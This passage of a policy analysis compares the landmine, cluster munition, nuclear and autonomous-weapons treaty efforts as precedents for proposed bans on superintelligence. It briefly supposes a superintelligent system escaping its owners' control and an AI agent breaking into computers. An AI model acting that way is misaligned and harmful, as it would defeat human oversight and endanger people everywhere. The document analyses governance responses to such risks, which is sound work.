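Casualties are harder to interpret. The campaign's researchers recorded about 25 a day in 1999, nine a day in 2013, and 19 a day in 2025, when the total was 6,929. These figures cover all landmines and other unexploded weapons. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, lay most improvised mines. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, three times as many as in 2020.

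Casualty totals also lag behind the use of the weapons. Syria's casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, largely because people were returning to land that was already dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). So neither the earlier fall nor the recent rise measures how well governments are complying. The treaty's clearest achievement is that 32 of its members have cleared all known minefields on their own territory. Few would have paid for so much clearance without a legal deadline and foreign aid, though some might have destroyed old stocks anyway.

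### Cluster munitions and the war in Ukraine

Nobody has accused a member of the cluster munitions treaty of using the weapons since governments adopted it in 2008, according to Handicap International. Members have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Countries that wanted to keep the weapons could stay out, which makes this record look better. But the treaty probably constrained at least some members. Britain used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 but has fought several campaigns without them since joining.

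The effect on the United States was weaker. Within weeks of the Dublin conference, the Pentagon announced that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017. Between July 2023 and October 2024, it announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2025). American officials argued that Russia was already using such weapons and that Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells.

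In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of another planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made munitions, which would go from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria belongs to the treaty, which forbids members from helping anyone transfer the weapons. In December 2025 the United States also voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, for the first time since the resolution began in 2015. Russia was the only other country to vote against it.

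Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them. According to Mines Action Canada, Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 in 2024, according to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026), which mistakenly describes all of them as deaths. The highest annual total was 1,172, in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. In 2025, 87 per cent of the casualties were in Ukraine. Neither Ukraine nor Russia belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so these casualties are little evidence of whether its members comply, but they show how little protection the treaty gives when both sides in a major war have not joined.

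Ukraine belongs to the landmine ban but never joined the cluster munitions ban, which allows a rough comparison. It openly accepted cluster munitions from the United States in July 2023, and the first American antipersonnel mines came sixteen months later. Membership in the landmine ban may have caused some of that delay, although the United States also had a stricter policy on mines than on cluster munitions.

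### Banks, pension funds and one manufacturer

Financial pressure on producers began before the cluster munitions treaty. In 2005 Norway's government pension fund started excluding companies that made the weapons, and in 2007 Belgium outlawed investment in them. More countries followed after the treaty was adopted. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counted 166 financial institutions with about $31 billion invested in producers in 2017, and 88 with about $9 billion in 2018.

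That fall exaggerates the effect on investors. Much of it happened because two large American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, dropped off the list of producers, so their shareholders were no longer counted. Textron had announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs, saying that the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Earlier that year the White House had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, whose air force was using the bombs in Yemen. Stigma thus ended production in the United States, even though it had never joined the treaty.

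It helped that cluster bombs were a small part of Textron's business. In 2020 Hanwha, a large South Korean company, responded to the same divestment pressure by moving its cluster munitions work into a separate firm. South Korea still makes the weapons. Divestment seems to work best on companies that sell many other products, and it has little effect on state arsenals or specialised firms with a government customer.

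### The nuclear ban's first review

The nuclear treaty is a harder test of the method because few countries own the weapons and those that do value them highly. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and several are modernising or enlarging their arsenals. None has attributed any reduction in its arsenal to the treaty.

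All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Their declaration called for an end to reliance on nuclear weapons and for human control over them.

Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims. The timing is suggestive, but veterans and victims in both countries had been campaigning for decades. Even if Parke is right, the treaty affected how two governments treat people harmed by past tests, not how many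 weapons they keep.

Governments agreed more easily on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons because those most likely to object were absent from the negotiations. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty includes five of the nuclear powers, and in May 2026 its review conference failed to agree on a text for the third time in a row.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland announced in April that it would also leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Abramson (2026, *Countries Leave Mine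 Ban Treaty*) calls these five withdrawals the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Military commanders had seen little need to leave the treaty. In 2022 Finland's armed forces said they did not consider the mines critical. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said that landmines did not work well against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields would take too many people. In December 2024 Estonia's commander said his country could defend itself without withdrawing. The ministers nevertheless wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their armies.

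These governments may have judged the danger differently from their commanders, or wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they took defence seriously. In either case, they expected little political backlash for readopting a weapon of modest value. They were largely right. At least 22 member governments expressed concern, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines itself described the overall reaction as "relatively muted". Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

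Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Its lawyers argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Ukraine joined. The campaign replied that the treaty prohibits mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. It also cited Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but this is a weaker argument because that article leaves open how war affects a treaty. Several governments have objected to the suspension, while Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including some that it drops from drones.

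American policy on antipersonnel mines has changed with each new president since Barack Obama, who restricted them in 2014. Donald Trump lifted most of the limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. The Common Dreams article *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration reversed the limits in 2025. It also describes visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but the system that may have been used can also carry antipersonnel ones.

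Countries are still joining the landmine treaty. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined since the start of 2025, Lebanon during a conflict. But none of the three is a military power, while Poland and Finland, which have withdrawn, have two of Europe's larger armies.

### Why the method suits landmines

A ban on weapons like landmines can do some good before the major powers join. If a hundred countries hold equal stocks and sixty destroy theirs, 60 per cent of the mines are gone regardless of what the others do. A country that clears its own fields also makes its farmers safer, even if its neighbours do nothing.

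Mines and cluster munitions also leave evidence in public. The campaign's monitoring project has no inspection powers, but its researchers can use hospital records, photographs and deminers' reports. They noticed signs of Ukrainian mine use partly through social media. The injuries that reveal a violation also help maintain the stigma, because campaigners can point to new victims.

Stigma has limits even under these favourable conditions. Ukraine's conduct fits the view of Scharre and Lamberth that fear of retaliation restrains armies more than disapproval does. Russia was already using both weapons extensively, so Ukraine had no protection to gain by holding back.

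### A superintelligence treaty without the builders

Only a few countries have companies close to the frontier of AI. If 190 governments renounced superintelligence and the United States and China did not, no leading project would have to stop. Such a treaty could still have some value by keeping new countries from entering the race. But it would not even partly protect its members from the projects already under way, because a system that escaped control in one country could harm people everywhere.

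Members of a superintelligence ban would have an advantage that opponents of landmines lacked, because the most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers, while any competent workshop can make a mine. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. A treaty that banned assistance, as the landmine treaty does, could oblige members to withhold such equipment from forbidden projects. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all joined, those projects would find it hard to expand, although they could keep using the chips they already had.

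These countries would have strong reasons to stay out. They depend on the United States for defence, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply of American parts for ASML's machines. The planned shipment through Bulgaria shows on a small scale how an ally's demands can conflict with a treaty's ban on assistance. Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the world's advanced chips, usually cannot join UN treaties.

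Treaty members could also close their markets to companies building superintelligence. Textron gave up cluster bombs partly because they had become hard to sell, and losing European customers would hurt a large AI company. But cluster bombs were only a small part of Textron's business. A company that expected superintelligence to be worth more than all its current products might accept the loss, particularly if its own government would fund the work.

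AI companies recruit researchers from many countries, so a treaty could require its members to punish citizens who worked on a forbidden project abroad. This would make recruitment harder if members passed the necessary laws, but more than 50 members of the landmine treaty still lack adequate legislation to enforce it. A skilled researcher might well be able to avoid punishment by changing citizenship.

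A treaty might still change opinion inside the countries building superintelligence. American campaigners, legislators and courts could cite it, as supporters of the landmine ban did for years in Washington, but Chinese citizens would have far less freedom to press their government. The campaign against landmines began after decades of injuries that it could show people. Autonomous weapons, for which campaigners also propose a treaty negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, leave visible victims too. An unfinished superintelligence would produce no comparable victims, and stigma against it would have to develop before the system was ready.

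## Autonomous weapons: why the campaign for a preemptive ban has stalled

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a law clinic at Harvard published *Losing Humanity*, which called on governments to ban weapons that would select and attack targets without a human decision. Armies then had almost none, apart from some defensive systems, and the campaigners hoped to repeat the success of the blinding-laser protocol. Fourteen years later such weapons are reaching the battlefield, and governments have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty on them. This is the closest precedent for a superintelligence prohibition, because it also concerns AI and the same powers would have to agree.

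### Eight years of talks

Within days of the publication of *Losing Humanity*, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban any type of weapon. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and a month later Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked states to pause development. Parties to the CCW began informal talks in May 2014. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter and, later, the Statement on Superintelligence.

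At the end of 2016 the CCW's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. SIPRI notes that the group is open to every party, so despite its name it works much like any other diplomatic conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) reports that the parties renewed the talks five minutes before midnight on the last day of their 2018 annual meeting, with less time and no clear objective. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which mostly restated existing law, such as that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

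The group tried to go further before the review conference of December 2021. SIPRI reports that India and Cuba in particular objected to most of the draft text, so the Belgian chair had to issue it as his own summary. Cuba wanted a ban and India did not, which suggests there was little common ground. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban. The conference gave the group another ten days of meetings.

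### Four votes and an agreed text

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Supporters also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, has voted on it every year since. The 2026 vote count comes from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty.

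| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | A UN report on governments' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Finish the expert group's text, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Move to negotiations in the CCW |

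The full Assembly votes again each December, and in 2023 it passed the resolution with 152 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024). Support in the committee has not grown since 2023, but supporters have kept their majority while asking for more each year. The United States no longer supports the resolution. In 2026 it voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, while China abstained.

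Meanwhile the expert group spent thirty days between 2024 and 2026 on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026. He described the agreed elements at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*:

- a description of what a lethal autonomous weapon is
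- confirmation that humanitarian law applies to it
- a requirement for control and human judgment, so that its users can obey the law
- measures to reduce risks throughout the weapon's life, based on understanding its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The group left open whether these elements would become law. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Delegates had argued for years about the human role. Britain, Germany and the Red Cross were among those who supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The American delegation objected that humanitarian law contained no such requirement. Human Rights Watch (2026)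 wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". If it applied only to "judgment", a government might argue that software can provide the control.

### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters wanted the next review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, to turn these elements into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). They left the negotiators to decide what to prohibit. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

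On the opening day, Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions. Most of the bargaining then took place in private.

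About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Sources differ on France and Germany. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists both among the opponents of a binding law, but also says European states supported or could accept a protocol. A year earlier, both countries had signed a working paper by states ready to move towards negotiations (United Nations (2025)).

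In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold describes the last night of the conference. The majority first gave up the word "protocol" and offered to negotiate an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still mentioned negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiating" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. Løvold is partisan, but the conference president confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

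The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to A News, the group is to advise governments in 2028 on the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol is one of the options. Governments have therefore not yet agreed to be bound by it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement" but admitted that Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). She insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity (A News). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", while a diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome "could have been much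 worse". The diplomat's view seems fair, since Russia could have blocked any extension.

### What stood in the way

For years, governments could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. A broad definition includes ship-mounted guns that, since about 1980, have fired at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor's approval. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition, covering only weapons that nobody could stop once started, that killed indiscriminately, and that learned in ways humans did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely constrain them.

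The lack of a definition explains the campaign's slow start better than its recent failure. Delegates have had a draft treaty text to negotiate from since 2023, when fourteen states submitted one (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). In September 2026 the CCW expert group agreed on a description of the weapons, but two months later Russia and the United States still opposed binding rules.

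These weapons are also hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, as Wallach warned. A drone that needs its operator's approval for each strike may require only a software update to strike without it. The wreckage of either version might contain the same camera, processor and explosive. Victims' injuries can prove that an attack took place, but not whether a person chose the target. Even a well-drafted rule would therefore be difficult to enforce.

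The war in Ukraine has shown why armies want autonomous targeting. Most attack drones there need a radio or cable link to a pilot, and both sides jam radio signals. Software that can recognise a target lets a drone finish its attack after losing contact. It may also allow one soldier to manage several drones. Governments could only guess at these advantages in 2012, but their officers can now see them in use. A ban would therefore no longer be fully preemptive, although widespread deployment has not happened yet, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

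If Royse's rule holds, states should resist a ban more as the weapon proves effective. The American shift from voting for the resolution to voting against it fits the rule, but a change of president could explain it equally well. Ukraine's position fits less well, because it has as much use for these drones as any country, yet Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported or could accept a protocol. Ukraine may expect the rules to restrain Russia more than Ukraine, or to leave the drones it needs legal.

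Rivals also have little reason to trust one another's promises, even when they oppose the same treaty, as Russia and the United States do. An army that kept a human in charge of every strike might lose to one that secretly did not, and neither could inspect the other's software during a war. This resembles the version of the earlier two-state example in which each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. A treaty would have to offer a good chance of catching cheats, which the technology makes difficult.

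### How the consensus rule weakens a text

Campaigners usually blame the consensus rule for the deadlock. Under consensus, a treaty can be only as strict as the government least willing to accept restrictions will allow, whereas majority voting would permit one about as strict as the median government would accept. The 163 votes in New York therefore gave supporters no way to force a decision in Geneva.

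The rule also affects bargaining, because a government that likes the status quo loses nothing when talks drag on. Supporters need an agreement, so they make concessions, as they did throughout the night of 20 November. Russia could wait, and had to concede only enough to keep its opponents from leaving the forum. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* suggested that a long mandate agreed in 2023 had this purpose, since it might keep work from developing in the General Assembly. Russia's delegate gave this suggestion some support in September 2026, when he told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

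But the same forum, also working by consensus, produced the laser ban in 1995. The United States stopped opposing a protocol that year because it had decided it could do without the weapon. The consensus rule lets a state block an agreement, but states use that power to protect their military interests. Majority voting could have produced a treaty by now, but Russia would have been free to stay out of it.

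### From a total ban to two tiers

The campaign originally demanded that governments forbid anyone to develop, produce or use fully autonomous weapons. This simple demand worked better for publicity than for negotiation, because delegates kept asking about missile defences and other systems their governments already had.

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended a two-tier approach, in which governments would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They would ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. For other autonomous weapons, they would restrict, for example, the types of target, the area and time in which the weapon operates, and the situations in which an army may use it. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal, but a drone that hunts individual soldiers would be banned.

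Stop Killer Robots adopted a similar position. It wants to ban systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate others. This approach attracted governments that would not have accepted the original ban. In November 2025 the working paper supported by France and Germany described the expert group's draft as good enough to start negotiations. More than 70 states had taken that position by early 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

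This was a sensible compromise, but it changed what the campaign could achieve. Armies are unlikely to want unpredictable weapons, so a ban on those might resemble the bans on seabed weapons, which required states to give up very little. States would have to give up more under the ban on targeting people, since drones in Ukraine attack soldiers as well as vehicles. Governments would also have to decide how predictable a weapon must be and how much human involvement counts as control.

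The November mandate does not commit governments to either tier. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. But delegates had removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" to satisfy Russia, so Russia can argue that the new instrument need not contain either.

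### A strategy borrowed from other weapons

Some of the difficulty may come from how campaigners made their case. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argued that it had copied those successful campaigns too closely and was unlikely to get a binding treaty without changing its strategy.

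In the three earlier campaigns, campaigners could point to a particular weapon and the injury it caused. Autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have, and the popular picture of a humanoid robot makes the subject seem like science fiction. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended a positive duty to keep humans in control of the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapon. Such a rule would not require a list of banned machines, and the expert group's text has since moved toward this approach.

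Rosert and Sauer also questioned the argument that autonomous weapons would kill civilians indiscriminately. Better engineering has not enabled landmines to tell a soldier from a child, but the software in autonomous weapons may improve. If it becomes more accurate than frightened soldiers, the argument could become a reason to use the weapons. Russia already claims that they could reduce harm. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

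They also advised being ready to leave the CCW for another forum. Events since then support their prediction, but not necessarily their remedies. Campaigners have moved towards calling for a duty of human control and often argue from dignity, but they still have no negotiating mandate. It is hard to see which argument would persuade a government that thinks it needs the weapon to win a war.

Advocates of prohibiting superintelligence can still learn from the point about accuracy. A case based on current AI systems' mistakes will weaken as the systems improve, even if the danger of losing control grows, so advocates need to explain why a more capable system could be more dangerous.

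### A treaty outside the convention

After the November conference, supporters have good reason to consider a separate treaty, like those on landmines and cluster munitions. Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and other countries to prepare one. They could negotiate it at their own conference or through the General Assembly.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes another option in Article 8 of the CCW. If a state proposes a new protocol in writing and at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference, open to all states. This would bypass a veto on starting talks, but the conference would still need to agree on how to make decisions, and opponents would probably insist on consensus again.

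A treaty without the military powers could pressure them in the same ways as the landmine treaty did, and it could constrain some important weapons producers if those producers' governments joined. Negotiators would not have to weaken the text for governments that did not intend to ratify it.

Opponents can point to the states bordering Russia, five of which have just left the landmine treaty. These states are unlikely to give up a more useful weapon while Russia keeps it. Violators would also be harder to stigmatize, because an army can deny that a drone acted by itself. A separate treaty is probably still worth having for its supporters, since the alternative is two more years of talks whose outcome Russia can block. But it might do little to limit the weapons in the wars where they matter most.

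### Weapons that serve their owners

The campaign has had much of the support that advocates of a superintelligence prohibition are trying to build. The UN Secretary-General, the pope, thousands of researchers and a large majority of governments back it. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons, though a campaigning organisation commissioned the poll. This support was not enough to win over Russia or the United States in November. Signatures and votes for prohibiting superintelligence might have as little effect on the governments leading in AI.

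Autonomous weapons and superintelligence differ in whom they endanger. An autonomous weapon can malfunction, hit its own side or start an unwanted battle, but its owner can usually expect to survive the mistake, so in the earlier two-state model almost any military gain makes the weapon worth building. Advocates of prohibition think a superintelligence would probably not serve its owner at all. If the governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons came to agree, they would have a selfish reason to want limits on superintelligence.

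The talks give some reason to doubt that this belief would be enough. Russia's delegate said in September that human control was important, but that each state should decide how to exercise it. A government could similarly accept that losing control of superintelligence would be a disaster, yet trust its own engineers to prevent it and reject any outside limit on their work.

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence would also have less time. The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons took place in May 2014, and the parties agreed on a description of the weapons more than twelve years later. In the meantime, the technology went from a few defensive systems to drones in combat. Diplomats can still try to restrict these weapons, but they may not be able to restrict superintelligence once it exists.

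Direct talks between the leading powers would at least avoid the need for consensus among 128 parties. Antena 3 reports that, according to American officials, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the conference, even as the United States hesitated to accept a binding treaty. Both governments would still have to want an agreement, and so far neither has said it would give up a useful AI system to get one.

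## The proposed superintelligence prohibition and its appeal to precedent

By December 2026, campaigners and legislators had written several texts that would prohibit superintelligence, but none had become law. The United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, had agreed in writing only to discuss its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

### The proposals and their status

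The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public support. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The Statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree. Its signatories interpret it in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory wrote in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause campaigners requested in 2023.

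The moratorium on commercial whaling suggests how a scientific condition for lifting a ban can lead to disputes. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits at zero and to review them by 1990. Its scientists later developed a method for calculating safe quotas, but opponents of whaling kept the moratorium in place, and Japan left the commission in 2019. Governments could similarly disagree over whether AI had become safe enough.

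Alongside the Statement, the institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, but many of those he counted may have wanted only regulation.

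In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train AI, restrict research and monitor specialised chips. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. They accept that their plan would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

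Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, reported soon afterwards in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that more than 70 parliamentarians had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. British governments control most of Parliament's timetable, so a bill they don't adopt seldom becomes law. If this bill passed, it would affect at least one leading developer, Google DeepMind in London, though its American owner could move the work abroad.

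Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the main American bill in early September and unveiled it on the 23rd, when it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). News reports therefore date the bill to both 3 and 23 September. Because of the early announcement, Perrigo (2026) could write about American and British bills on 8 September in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

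The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Statement describes conditions for lifting a ban. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department issued safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), but bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and Donald Trump could veto it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

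### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in the autumn and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither version mentions prohibiting anything.

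Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes his narrower statement that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

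The leaders did not put this understanding into a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government is known to have published results from a separate session of the dialogue. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

The incident channel may still be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. But both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

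### Pacing and prohibition

In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, and the UN Secretary-General used similar words. Pacing differs from prohibition because it would slow companies' progress towards superintelligence but still let them reach it before anyone had learned to control it. A prohibition would bar them from building superintelligence until the control problem was solved.

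A slowdown that added three years could give researchers time to find a solution and governments time to negotiate, so Miotti goes too far in arguing that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction. But if solving the problem takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might, slowing down would only postpone the danger.

Many of the agreements that advocates cite are precedents for pacing a technology rather than banning it. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers in 1972 but kept improving the missiles. Sanders compares a superintelligence agreement to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, presumably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under that treaty, the two countries went beyond a cap and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under inspection. But they had already built and deployed those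 missiles, and they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Checking the precedents that advocates cite

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues connect their draft to existing agreements, including the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The protocol is good evidence that governments can act before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but it gives little support to the rest of the draft because it leaves development legal and has no inspections.

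In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites a wider set of treaties, including Soviet–American nuclear agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He lists several differences between AI and these cases, including that private companies develop AI, that not everyone yet sees it as dangerous, and that its expected benefits could be much larger.

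Two of his examples need correcting. He cites the biological and chemical weapons conventions as evidence that the international community forbids some kinds of research, but their bans start at development and don't cover research. The Montreal Protocol did not originally ban CFCs. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their production and use of them, and in 1990, as substitutes became available, they agreed to a full phase-out. By then CFCs had been on the market for about sixty years.

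A better precedent for restricting research is the American law on nuclear secrets, which Scher also describes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 a judge stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so higher courts never decided whether the law was constitutional. However, the law covers only one country and a subject in which the government employed most of the experts.

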